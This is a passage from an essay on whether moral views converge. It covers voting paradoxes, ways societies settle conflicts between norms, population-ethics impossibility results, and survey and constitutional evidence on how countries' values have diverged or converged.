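Suppose a town can build a hospice, a nursery or a shelter. Two-thirds of voters prefer the hospice to the nursery, two-thirds prefer the nursery to the shelter, and two-thirds prefer the shelter to the hospice. Whichever one the town builds, a majority would have preferred another. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

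Exploration would make the paradox more common if people ranked options at random. With a very large number of voters, the chance that no option beats every other is about 9% with three options, 18% with four, 25% with five and 49% with ten (figures collected in Harrison-Trainor 2020, *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*). Two of the eight patterns in which three options can beat one another are cycles, but cycles occur less than a quarter of the time because each voter's own ranking is consistent, so an option that beats one rival is also likely to beat the other.

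Real voters don't rank options at random. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 people per election. They turned people's ratings of parties or candidates into rankings and compared every pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections produced a cycle. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they gave more weight to groups of voters that the survey had under-represented. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) also found that American elections in which voters rank the candidates almost always had one who would beat each of the others one to one.

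This is probably because a few broad disagreements, such as the one between left and right, shape most people's preferences. If everyone judges parties by how close they are to their own position on a single scale, cycles can't occur. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined rankings from many areas, including sport. In 86% of them, one option beat all the others, but this was true of only 37% of the rankings of cities, perhaps because people can compare cities in many unrelated ways. New moral questions might therefore produce cycles if they divide people along new lines, but majorities should stay consistent if the questions split people into the same two camps as before, however hostile the camps are.

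Another paradox may be more common. Three judges must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The first judge accepts both points. The second thinks the contract was valid but he didn't break it, and the third thinks he broke it but it wasn't valid. A majority accepts each point, yet a majority finds him not liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) treats this and Condorcet's paradox as versions of the same problem, in which each person's answers to a set of linked questions are consistent but the majority's answers aren't.

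List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often a majority's verdicts would be inconsistent. If each judge has a 30% chance of accepting both points, a 25% chance of accepting only the first, a 25% chance of accepting only the second, and a 20% chance of accepting neither, the verdicts are inconsistent 11% of the time with 3 judges, 71% with 101, and almost always with 1,001. The rate rises because, in a large group, about 55% of judges accept each point but only about 30% accept both. If each judge is instead more than 50% likely to accept both points, large groups are almost never inconsistent.

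This matters for morality because people often settle related questions separately. A public might agree that the state should provide every treatment that works and that taxes should not rise, while a majority rejects the spending cuts that would make both possible. A group can restore consistency by voting only on the reasons or only on the conclusion, but it then ignores what a majority thinks about the rest. List's calculations show when such inconsistencies are likely, but not how often public opinion actually has the pattern that produces them.

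### How people settle conflicts

Courts often settle conflicts between laws with three old maxims. A higher law, such as a constitution, overrides a lower one, a later law overrides an earlier one, and a specific law overrides a general one. The maxims avoid the difficulty of ranking moral rules by importance, because they rank laws by source, date and scope. But they can conflict with each other, as when an older law is more specific than a newer one. They are also of little use outside the law, where norms such as keeping promises have no known date.

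Exceptions are more flexible but usually need rules of their own. When Britain introduced conscription in 1916, it exempted people who objected to fighting on grounds of conscience. Tribunals then had to decide whose objections were sincere, and whether men who refused to be soldiers should have to do other war work.

Another method is to let different groups live by different rules, as the German princes did after 1555. Israel leaves marriage to religious authorities, so Jews, Muslims and Christians there each marry under their own rules. The conflict returns when people cross the boundaries between groups. Couples of different religions usually can't marry in Israel, so some marry abroad, and the state registers their marriages when they come home.

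Repealing a law doesn't always settle a conflict between norms for good, even though it looks like the cleanest solution. Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, which removed a conflict with freedom of expression. In 2023, after a series of Quran burnings, its parliament banned the improper treatment of important religious texts. The repeal had not changed how strongly believers felt about their scriptures or how other countries would react to the burnings.

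A conflict is more likely to stay settled if people abandon the concept behind it. Around 1800, a British army officer who refused a duel risked disgrace, and one who killed his opponent risked a trial for murder. Officers no longer face this choice, because hardly anyone thinks honour requires a man to fight over an insult. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Matthieu Queloz (2025) says that adopting a concept opens up a new pattern of reasoning and that abandoning it closes the pattern off. He focuses mainly on concepts such as chivalry and blasphemy, which both describe an action and give people a reason to do or avoid it. When people give up such a concept, every conflict that depended on it disappears, along with any good the concept did.

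Inventions and money can remove conflicts too. In the early 1960s, Seattle had far too few kidney machines, so a committee of local citizens chose which patients would get treatment, using criteria such as their jobs, families and churchgoing. Critics were appalled when a magazine described this. In 1972, Congress extended public health insurance to nearly all Americans with kidney failure. Once almost everyone could get treatment, hospitals no longer had to decide whose life was worth more, although doctors still have to ration kidneys for transplant.

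The machines caused the conflict, and a larger supply of them then removed most of it. This counts against the version of the complexity argument in which exploration only adds conflicts.

### Adjusting principles and judgements

Some people try to settle many conflicts at once by finding a more general principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a method for doing this that he called reflective equilibrium. People start with their considered judgements, the ones they make calmly and feel confident about, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible, and continue until their principles and judgements all fit together. In the wider version, they also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

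Suppose Maria believes people should always save as many lives as they can. She realises that this would allow a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. She is more confident that this would be wrong than she was in her principle, so she replaces the principle with a ban on killing one person to save others. But she also thinks the driver of a runaway tram is allowed to steer it away from five people and towards one. She has to change her new principle, change her mind about the driver, or find a difference between the two cases that matters.

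Each revision settles one conflict, and testing the revised principle may reveal another. Maria's principles may still improve, because each has to fit more cases than the last. A standard objection is that the method only makes people's prejudices more orderly. A slaveholder, for example, could make his principles fit his judgements very well. Including other theories and other people's objections makes such a fit harder to achieve, but not impossible.

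In reflective equilibrium, an ethical theory is something a person might one day finish. A theory can also be seen as a compressed record of past moral judgements, together with a way of learning from new ones. Nobody can remember a separate verdict for every situation, but many verdicts follow from a short principle such as "treat people fairly". This compression loses some information. If a principle matches 950 of someone's 1,000 judgements, they have to change their mind about the other 50, add exceptions, or live with the mismatch.

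On this view, theories that give the same advice today can differ in how they respond to something new:

- A person who judges actions by their consequences can change course as soon as the predicted consequences change. This helps in unfamiliar situations, but a mistaken or self-serving prediction could justify something terrible.
- Fixed rules are harder to bend, which makes the people who follow them easier to trust. But rules adapt slowly, and pressure may build up until people abandon them altogether.
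- People who try to develop good character adjust gradually, but they may only become better at whatever their culture happens to admire.

If new cases keep arriving, people may spend their whole lives revising their views without ever reaching equilibrium. Their revisions still limit the number of unsettled conflicts. In the arithmetic above, a society whose backlog has levelled off at 60 is settling 12 conflicts a year, and the backlog would soon grow far beyond 60 if it stopped.

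Learning can also replace the concepts in which people express their values. An egoist cares only about his own future pleasure, while a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Suppose both accept the British philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to change, but the egoist can no longer draw a sharp line around "my future self". If he cares about people who are only partly him, he may come to care about others too, which would bring his values closer to the utilitarian's.

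In other cases, a new concept leads people to disagree. For example, two people might both think it is wrong to coerce anyone. They then come to see the mind as a collection of parts with different aims, and they notice that one part often uses guilt to make the others obey. One of them decides that this is a kind of coercion and tries to stop doing it. The other thinks that coercion can only happen between people. Their old concept of coercion didn't settle the question, so they now disagree about coercion, though they used to agree.

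We could measure how far morality converges by how often better concepts bring values together instead of dividing them. But it is hard to decide which ways of carrying a value over to a new concept are reasonable. For example, an egoist could insist on caring only about the body he has now, and another person could call that irrational. If people disagree about which changes are reasonable, they may also disagree about whether values have converged for good reasons.

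### Conflicts that reasoning uncovers

The conflict over brain death began with a machine, but people can also find conflicts without any change in the world. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *notes on ethics*, distinguishes several ways values change. People learn new facts, such as which creatures respond to pain. They also seem to weigh their values differently when they learn something new. And they use thought experiments to find inconsistencies in their theories.

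Population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, has many examples of this last kind. In "An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies" (2000), the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations by their members' well-being can meet all of these conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
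2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
3. For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one whose life is slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
4. There is some population of people with excellent lives that is not worse than any population of people with lives barely worth living, however large.
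5. It is never better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are worth living.
6. A perfectly equal population is at least as good as an unequal one of the same size with less total well-being.

A numerical example shows part of the conflict. Suppose the excellent population in the fourth condition is a million people with a well-being of 100. Add 99 million people with a well-being of 1, without affecting the others. If adding them isn't bad, the larger population is at least as good as the original million. Its total well-being is 199 million. By the sixth condition, 100 million people all with a well-being of 2 are at least as good as this larger population, because their well-being is equal and its total is higher, at 200 million. By the first condition, 100 million people with a well-being of 3 are better still. So 100 million people with lives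 barely worth living are better than the original million, which contradicts the fourth condition.

Arrhenius's proof rules out the obvious reply that adding the 99 million people was bad, even though their lives were worth living and they harmed nobody. Together with the other conditions, that reply implies that adding people whose lives are not worth living would sometimes be better, which contradicts the fifth condition.

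Anna's conflict between her two promises would disappear if the airline moved the flight, but no change of circumstances could make Arrhenius's six conditions compatible, so people have to give up at least one of them. Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement in 2021 saying that a theory could be adequate even if it violated the fourth condition, which rules out what Parfit named the "repugnant conclusion".

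Anyone who held all six beliefs before 2000 was already inconsistent, so Arrhenius only discovered the conflict. More thinking can therefore increase the number of known conflicts while the number of actual conflicts stays the same or falls. Arrhenius's conflict is less urgent than that of a lawyer whose client has lied under oath, because no government has had to choose between a million excellent lives and 100 million mediocre ones. But some real decisions, such as how much to spend on helping people have children, affect both how many people will live and how good their lives will be.

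### Whether people should remove every conflict

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that conflicts between obligations differ from conflicts between beliefs. Someone who notices that they believe a train leaves at nine and also that it leaves at ten has a reason to drop one belief. But if Anna drives Carla to the airport instead of keeping her promise to Ben, her choice doesn't show that the promise was never binding. She still owes him an apology, and perhaps help on another day. Williams took the regret people feel in such cases as a sign that the defeated obligation was real.

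Williams later disagreed with the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin about whether political values conflict. Dworkin thought that liberty and equality, properly understood, do not. He defined liberty to exclude any freedom to violate other people's rights, and on that definition a fair tax does not reduce it. Williams replied that people who have to pay a tax they opposed have lost some liberty and have something to complain about, even if the tax is justified.

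Queloz takes up this debate in his book, asking what needs a concept serves as well as how neatly it fits into a theory. He argues that a concept's theoretical faults can be practical virtues. Williams's concept of liberty lets people who lose a vote say what they have lost, and reminds the winners that they owe the losers an explanation. Dworkin's definition would settle a conflict in theory without returning any of the money.

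Barbaro and Kurella mention theorists who defend even majority cycles as a protection for minorities, because when any winning coalition can be beaten by another, the losers of one vote have a chance of winning a later one.

Some inconsistencies have no value. If one regulation requires a factory to keep a door locked and another requires it to keep the same door open, the conflict protects nobody and somebody should change the rules. But in conflicts like the one over liberty, people on each side are defending something that would be a loss to give up. More conflicts like this would make decisions harder, but might also mean that people were considering more interests. According to the convergence argument, previously ignored groups will gain a say. Each of these groups could add conflicts of this kind.

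### What it would take to measure the two rates

No one seems to have measured how fast any society's moral conflicts appear or how fast people settle them, so the fifth premise of the complexity argument is neither confirmed nor refuted. Measuring the complexity of a legal code would not test the premise, because it would not show how many conflicts the code contains. Brown and Ventura (2022), who study how computers might design ethical systems, consider judging legal codes this way, using the mathematics of how far information can be compressed. They describe such tools as potentially sound in theory but "fundamentally impractical".

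Researchers would first need rules for deciding what counts as one conflict and when it is settled. They could, for example, treat a conflict as settled once at least 90% of people give the same answer in surveys, or once ten years have passed without a serious legal challenge. They would also have to record reopened conflicts, as the Danish law on religious texts shows. They should count conflicts that reasoning uncovers separately from those that new circumstances create, and give more weight to conflicts that affect many people or force them to make terrible choices.

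A list of conflicts between norms compiled from memory would be misleading, because people remember the disputes that are still going on and forget many that their grandparents settled. The number of unsettled conflicts would seem to have grown even if it hadn't. Researchers could avoid this by randomly sampling newspapers, sermons and court records from each decade, listing the conflicts they find, and following each one forward. Recent conflicts have also had less time to be settled. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they have statistical methods for estimating survival times from incomplete records.

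Researchers could start with American federal appeals courts. Courts in different regions sometimes interpret the same statute in opposite ways, and lawyers track these disagreements because the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve them. Counting how many begin and end each year would show whether conflicts appear faster than they are settled in one legal system. Many of the disagreements concern tax or procedure, so researchers would have to count only those that involve moral questions, such as disputes about discrimination, punishment or religious freedom.

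## What two centuries of laws and four decades of surveys show

Measuring how much countries differ in their laws and values is easier than counting the moral conflicts within one country. Records of laws go back to the eighteenth century, and the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, began in 1981. If the convergence argument is right, the differences between countries should have shrunk as they traded and communicated more.

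### Two measures of convergence

One way to measure convergence is to check whether the spread between societies falls. Researchers often measure that spread with the standard deviation of the country averages, which is zero when every country has the same average. Another way to measure convergence is to check whether the societies furthest behind change fastest.

Suppose approval of a practice rises from 20% to 40% in one country and from 60% to 85% in another. Both countries move in the same direction, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 45 points. The first country still appears to be catching up if we compare growth rates, because its approval doubles while the second's rises by only 42%. It appears to be falling further behind if we compare disapproval rates, because its rate goes from twice the second country's (80% and 40%) to four times (60% and 15%).

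Faster change in countries that start behind doesn't guarantee a smaller gap either. If approval in the first country had risen from 20% to 100% while approval in the second stayed at 60%, the gap would still be 40 points.

The gap between two countries can also widen before they agree, as in the next example, where one follows the same path as the other a generation later.

| Generation | Leader | Follower | Gap in points |
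|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 |

A researcher with data from the first three generations would report divergence, and one with data from the last three would report convergence. Forty years of surveys cover less than two generations.

### Voting, executions and same-sex relations

Laws that a country either has or lacks need a slightly different measure, the chance that two countries picked at random differ. If a share p of countries has the law, this chance is 2p(1 − p). It is zero when no country has the law, rises to 50% when half do, and falls back to zero when all do.

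Almost every country that holds elections now lets women vote in them. In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Finland followed in 1906, France in 1944, and Switzerland in 1971, twelve years after its male voters rejected the idea. Saudi women first voted in 2015, in local elections. There have been few outright reversals, although New Jersey, which had let women with property vote since 1776, stopped in 1807. Women can also lose the vote when everyone does, as in Afghanistan, which has held no elections since the Taliban took power in 2021.

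National laws on the death penalty have moved in a common direction while becoming less alike, because abolition is only about halfway through. Venezuela abolished the death penalty for all crimes in 1863, but only 16 countries had done so by 1977, according to Amnesty International, which campaigns for abolition. By the end of 2024, 113 had. The share of countries rose from roughly 10% to 57% between 1977 and 2024, so the chance that two countries picked at random differ rose from about 18% to 49%.

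Amnesty also counted 32 countries that kept the death penalty only for exceptional crimes, such as those committed in wartime, or had stopped using it in practice. Counting them as having abolished it lowers the chance of a difference to about 40%. But China, India, the United States and Indonesia keep the death penalty, so most of the world's people live in countries that have not abolished it. Amnesty recorded 1,518 executions in 2024, the most since 2015, not counting the thousands it believes China carried out. Some countries have also reversed abolition, such as the Philippines, which abolished the death penalty in 1987, restored it in 1993 and abolished it again in 2006.

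Laws on sex between men have reversed more often. France dropped its ban in 1791, while Britain kept its ban until the 1960s and spread similar laws through its empire. About 65 of the 193 members of the United Nations still criminalize consensual same-sex relations, so two members picked at random have about a 45% chance of differing on whether it is a crime. An Indian court struck down the country's colonial-era ban in 2009, and the Supreme Court restored it in 2013, then struck it down in 2018. Iraq passed a new ban in 2024, and Burkina Faso did so in 2025.

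Many of these changes were not independent decisions. Roughly half of the countries that still ban sex between men were once under British rule. From the 1990s, the Council of Europe, an organisation that promotes human rights, expected new members to abolish the death penalty, and several eastern European countries did so partly for that reason. A legal change made to join an organisation is weak evidence that citizens found the arguments for it convincing. Researchers who treat every such country as a separate test of a theory will also be too confident in the result. This is called Galton's problem, after the nineteenth-century scientist Francis Galton, who raised it about customs that societies copy from one another.

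### Shared rights in constitutions

Constitutions allow a broader comparison, because each contains many rights. Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons recorded which of 74 rights appeared in each of 680 constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2006 (*Getting to Rights*, 2013). They call the result a "qualified convergence".

Almost every right became more common after it first appeared. About nine in ten present-day constitutions protect freedom of religion and freedom of expression, but most of the 74 rights appear in fewer than half. Constitutions also came to differ more in how many rights they contain. Fourteen recent ones contain more than 50 each, while others contain no more than was typical in the nineteenth century.

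The spread of a right can make constitutions either more or less alike. In 1948, no national constitution mentioned a right to the free development of one's personality. About 22% of those written since do, so two of them picked at random have a 34% chance of differing on it. Bans on torture, however, have become common enough to make constitutions more alike. Elkins and colleagues found a ban in 187 of 552 constitutions adopted before 1984, when the United Nations adopted its convention against torture, and in 137 of 166 adopted later. Two constitutions from the earlier group have a 45% chance of differing on the ban, compared with 29% for two from the later group.

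Elkins and colleagues think the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gave people writing later constitutions a list to work from. The nine constitutions written in 1947 had 17.6 of the 74 rights on average, and the six written in 1949 had 31. Among rights that were equally old and equally common in 1948, those in the Declaration appeared about 50% more often in later constitutions. But the rights in the Declaration were already spreading faster than the others before 1948, so its drafters may have chosen rights that would have become popular anyway.

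The great powers don't seem to have dictated the Declaration's list of rights. The constitutions most similar to the Declaration at the time were those of Haiti and Iceland, both only a few years old. A constitution's age predicted how closely it matched, but the country's wealth, region and side in the Second World War did not. This is better evidence for the convergence argument than the spread of colonial laws is, because weak states as well as strong ones had already adopted similar rights.

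### Two families of constitutions

In *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, Law and Versteeg (2011) studied national constitutions from 1946 to 2006 and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They found that two scores, one reflecting how many rights a constitution has and the other its ideology, could account for 90% of the variation in constitutional rights.

"Libertarian" constitutions, at one end of the ideological scale, mainly protect people from the state. They tend to include the right to a lawyer, the presumption of innocence and bans on torture and arbitrary arrest. "Statist" constitutions, at the other end, give the state wide responsibilities. They tend to include rights to work, education, food and health care, and often list citizens' duties.

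In 1946, more than 40% of constitutions were near the middle of this scale. The share fell to just under 30% in 1966, about 25% in 1986 and 20% in 2006. Constitutions within each family became more alike while the families moved apart. Something similar happens to opinions in models where people ignore anyone whose views differ too much from their own.

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Law and Versteeg put more emphasis on how countries combine rights, but they also found a growing core of rights that most constitutions share, which now includes the right to form a political party and the right to join a union or strike. Elkins and colleagues, who put more emphasis on the rights that spread, also found that constitutions increasingly vary.

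The two families of constitutions may not represent two moralities. Libertarian constitutions are especially common in countries that inherited the English legal tradition, and Britain gave many colonies ready-made bills of rights at independence. Britain appears among the most libertarian cases, although it has provided free health care since 1948. A country can take responsibility for people's welfare through ordinary laws without mentioning it in its constitution.

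Countries with similar constitutions can also differ greatly. According to Law and Versteeg, the constitutions of Luxembourg and North Korea are both strongly statist, and both contain rights to work, rest, free education and private property. *Constitutionalism with Adjectives* (2023) describes more generally how constitutions with similar wording can rest on different principles and go with different behaviour. However, Elkins and colleagues found that governments tended to treat people better after ratifying human rights treaties and adding the same rights to their constitutions. This may be partly because governments that already intended to improve were more willing to take both steps.

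### Values in 76 countries

Surveys measure people's beliefs more directly than laws do. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker used three rounds of the World Values Survey, covering 65 societies. They found that economic development went with a shift away from absolute moral rules and towards tolerance and trust. But societies with Protestant, Orthodox, Islamic or Confucian histories remained distinct even when they had similar incomes. Inglehart expected modernising societies to follow "parallel trajectories", moving in the same direction without converging.

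Later evidence suggests that countries' values have moved apart. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, it converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the spread between country averages. Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 values.

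Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of teaching children to obey. Questions about divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven most divergent. Average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa changed little.

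The pairs of countries that they describe show how different the paths behind such figures can be:

| Question | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of obedience in children | Australia, 39% to 18% | Pakistan, 32% to 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong, 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Importance of responsibility in children | Canada, 53% to 47% | Hong Kong, 19% to 52% | 34 to 5 points |

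Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions. On homosexuality, Canada's and Hong Kong's scores rose by almost the same proportion, but the gap between them grew by half. On responsibility, their scores moved in opposite directions and converged.

The overall divergence is also smaller than the largest figures suggest. In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, Talhelm (2026) puts the average rise in spread across the 40 values at 28%. In Jackson and Medvedev's statistical model, the rise is only about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. Some of it could have come from adding more varied countries, since the survey began with few. But the divergence also appeared among the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not diverge further in the 2010s.

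This levelling off may mean that Western countries are ahead on a path that others will follow, and that the gap is near its widest. The argument-advantage model predicts the same pattern for liberals and conservatives within a country. But values might equally stay as far apart as they are now. Countries such as Pakistan, where more people came to value obedience, were not following Australia's path even slowly.

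Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values relative to distant ones. The statistical link between geographical closeness and similar values grew from 0.16 in the first survey round to 0.35 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 means no link. Jackson and Medvedev interpret this as convergence within regions. However, the link could also have grown if differences in values between neighbours stayed the same while those between regions widened. Countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values.

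### Why contact and wealth might divide countries

In Jackson and Medvedev's analysis, a country's wealth predicted how far its values were from the world's middle, mainly because rich Western countries had become unusual. How globalised a country was did not predict this distance. Rich East Asian countries did not adopt the same values as rich Western ones to the same extent, so wealth alone can't explain why the Western countries became unusual.

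Talhelm suggests that modernisation can reveal old differences in values. People who are poor and insecure have few choices, so they live in similar ways whatever they value. When they have more money and freedom, they use it to pursue the values they already had. Contact with foreigners may also make people more aware of what distinguishes them, and more attached to it. These ideas fit the divergence on obedience, but such a theory also has to predict when differences will shrink. Talhelm concedes this, and notes that modernisation has lowered birth rates almost everywhere.

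He also points to China, where growing rice once required neighbours to share irrigation and labour. Provinces with more rice farming tend to have lower divorce rates and more three-generation households. The correlation between rice farming and a set of such indicators rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although rice-growing provinces grew rich slightly faster than others. With only about thirty provinces, a rise of this size could easily be due to chance, and living arrangements are at best indirect evidence about morality.

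Divergence doesn't show that the complexity argument is right either. That argument predicts disagreement about new techniques and concepts, but most of the values that diverged furthest concern old questions that some countries now answer differently. People were arguing about divorce, suicide and obedience long before 1981.

### Average countries and average people

Whether the world is changing also depends on whether one counts countries or people. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* (Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 countries with about 86% of the world's adults. It combines answers to three survey questions into a score, with 100 the most egalitarian. The questions are whether women have an equal right to jobs, whether university matters as much for girls as for boys, and whether women make equally good political leaders.

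Between 1995 and 2022, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5, while the average adult's rose only from 52.7 to 55.2. Support for equality grew in Western countries, which already had the highest scores, and fell in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the mainly Muslim countries of North Africa and nearby regions. Almost every country with elections now lets women vote, but opinions on whether women are fit to lead differ more between countries than they used to.

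Part of the difference between the two averages comes from population growth, which was faster in less egalitarian countries. Akaliyski and colleagues estimate that the average adult's score would have reached 57.0 if each country had kept its 1995 share of the world's population. They also found that women with less egalitarian views tend to have more children and have them earlier, and other studies suggest that parents pass on such views. The world's average opinion can therefore shift without anyone changing their mind. The convergence argument leaves out this effect because it is based on the assumption that views spread only through reasons and cooperation.

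### Acceptance of gay people

Attitudes to homosexuality have diverged more than any other value in the survey, and other surveys show the same pattern. In *Polarized Progress* (2018), Andrew Flores and Andrew Park combined surveys from 141 countries and concluded that the most accepting countries had generally become more accepting since 1981, while the least accepting had become less accepting.

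The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked whether society should accept homosexuality. In the United States, the share who said yes rose from 51% in 2002 to 72% in 2019. In Kenya, it rose from 1% to 14%, so the gap between the two countries grew from 50 to 58 percentage points even though acceptance rose in both. Acceptance rose quickly in some other countries outside the West. In India, for example, it rose from 15% in 2014 to 37% in 2019.

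Acceptance may not keep rising in the most accepting countries, however. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who consider same-sex relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, and was still 64% in 2025. If such declines continue, the gap between countries could shrink because the most accepting ones become less accepting, which is hardly the kind of convergence that the convergence argument predicts.

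Homosexuality gets a lot of attention in these surveys partly because people disagree about it. The World Values Survey has never regularly asked whether it is justifiable to own slaves, fight duels or burn heretics, since the answers would be nearly the same everywhere, though a survey from 1750 might have included all three. Researchers who choose questions that divide people today will miss much of the agreement that people reached earlier, as well as disagreements that nobody has yet thought to ask about.

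The 40 values can therefore show that countries diverged on those questions over four decades, but not that morality as a whole diverged. A common direction of change is easier to find. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011.

### Beings that people stopped caring about

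In the essay "The Narrowing Circle", the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people notice the groups that have entered the circle of moral concern and overlook those that have left it. He disputes the common view that the end of slavery, votes for women and the acceptance of gay people are parts of one trend, in which people extend moral concern to ever more beings.

Gwern's most striking examples are gods and other supernatural beings. In the passages quoted by the Reddit user guzey, he says that ancient people treated gods as present in the world and respected their wishes and possessions. Most modern societies give such beings no weight. His other examples include ancestors' graves, family estates, fetuses and prisoners.

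The natural reply is that people who stop believing in a river god disregard its interests because they think it doesn't exist, not because they think its interests don't matter. Gwern thinks this reply makes the theory of the widening circle too easy to defend, since its supporters can define away whatever is excluded. He has a point, because people have often justified cruelty with mistaken claims about what others can feel. Some followers of the philosopher René Descartes, for instance, denied that animals feel pain. But the reply is right when the claim about the excluded being is true, and shared well-being requires concern only for beings that have a well-being.

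The change has also gone in more than one direction. In 2017, New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in line with the beliefs of the Māori who regard it as an ancestor.

Gwern's claim about fetuses fits recent decades better than the longer record. Roman law treated a fetus as part of its mother's body, and Roman parents could abandon newborn babies. English common law was fairly lenient about abortion before a woman felt the fetus move, until Parliament made it a serious crime in 1803. According to Law and Versteeg, Venezuela became the first country to protect fetuses in its constitution in 1947, followed by Ecuador in 1967 and Chile in 1976.

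Since the 1990s, by contrast, more than 60 countries have relaxed their abortion laws, and only a few, including Poland and the United States, have made abortion harder to get. Ireland added protection for fetuses to its constitution in 1983 and removed it in 2018. Legal protection for fetuses has therefore grown and then shrunk, at different times in different countries. A country that permits abortion may still give fetuses some weight. Many countries allow abortion freely only in the early months, and voters may support these laws because they give more weight to women's interests.

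The treatment of prisoners is a weaker example. Around 1800, English law allowed execution for about 200 offences, and many governments had only recently stopped torturing suspects to extract confessions. Most prisoners today can at least appeal to a ban on torture, even where guards break it.

The strongest evidence on Gwern's side is the number of people in prison. The share of Americans in state and federal prisons rose from about 1 in 1,000 in the early 1970s to about 1 in 200 by 2008. Many prisoners lost the right to vote, in some states for life. Over the same period, American courts continued to forbid whipping prisoners, which Arkansas had allowed until the 1960s. Americans had become more willing to imprison people even as they grew less willing to punish them physically.

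## Whether long reflection would end in agreement

Four decades of surveys may be too short to show whether moral argument leads to agreement. Some philosophers think past agreement on issues such as slavery is already good reason to expect more. Others reply that people often came to agree for reasons that had little to do with argument.

### From agreement to moral facts

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith argues as follows:

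1. In the past, people had moral disagreements that seemed as hopeless as today's, over slavery, workers' rights and democracy, for example.
2. Moral argument helped to remove many of these disagreements.
3. We therefore have reason to think that fully rational people would also come to agree about today's disputes.
4. The best explanation of this tendency is that there are moral truths, which people find by reasoning.

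The convergence argument needs only the first three steps, but Smith also needs the fourth because he is defending moral realism. In his view, what is right depends on what people would want if they were fully rational, so if fully rational people wanted different things, there would be no moral facts.

The American philosopher Michael Huemer made a broader case in 2016, pointing to a worldwide trend towards liberal views on war, slavery, torture, execution, colonisation and votes for women. He thinks this trend has lasted for millennia and sped up in the last two centuries. By liberal views he means that people are moral equals, that each has a dignity others must respect, and that coercion and violence need a justification. He explains the trend by arguing that people can grasp moral truths by reason, much as they grasp mathematical ones, and grasp them better as they overcome their biases.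 In his view, anyone who rejects this explanation has to believe that many separate changes went the same way by coincidence.

The trend is less uniform than Huemer suggests, since countries' values have moved apart on most questions in the World Values Survey. But he is right that some changes, such as the abolition of slavery, have reached almost every country.

Huemer also argues that people who reject realism can't count lasting disagreement as evidence against moral facts without counting agreement as evidence for them. This follows from the rules of probability, but one can be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose we start out thinking that realism has a 50% chance of being true. We also think that worldwide agreement has a 95% chance of arising if realism is true, and a 90% chance if it is false, because trade and imitation would probably produce it anyway. Agreement then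 raises the probability of realism to only 51%, whereas lasting disagreement would have lowered it to 33%. So agreement is strong evidence for moral facts only if it would have been unlikely without them.

### Agreement for other reasons

In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan (2019) grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged and asks what else could have caused the convergence. He calls a cause "arational" if it does not involve people weighing reasons for and against a moral claim.

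Some arational causes operate during moral arguments. Speakers can win people over with eloquence or good looks, and listeners may go along with a majority because they are afraid to stand out. In a 1936 experiment, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light in a dark room. The light seemed to move, and people gave very different estimates of how far. When they gave their estimates aloud in groups, the estimates converged on a false answer. Hassan attributes this to fear of standing out, but many people kept to their group's estimate when Sherif later tested them alone, so they may have sincerely treated the others' answers as evidence.

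Other causes need no argument at all:

- People may want a shared rule more than they want any particular one, as when a football team has to choose a colour for its shirts.
- Rulers can reward people who adopt their values. Hassan suggests that Scandinavian nobles converted to Christianity partly because of the wealth of the Christians they met.
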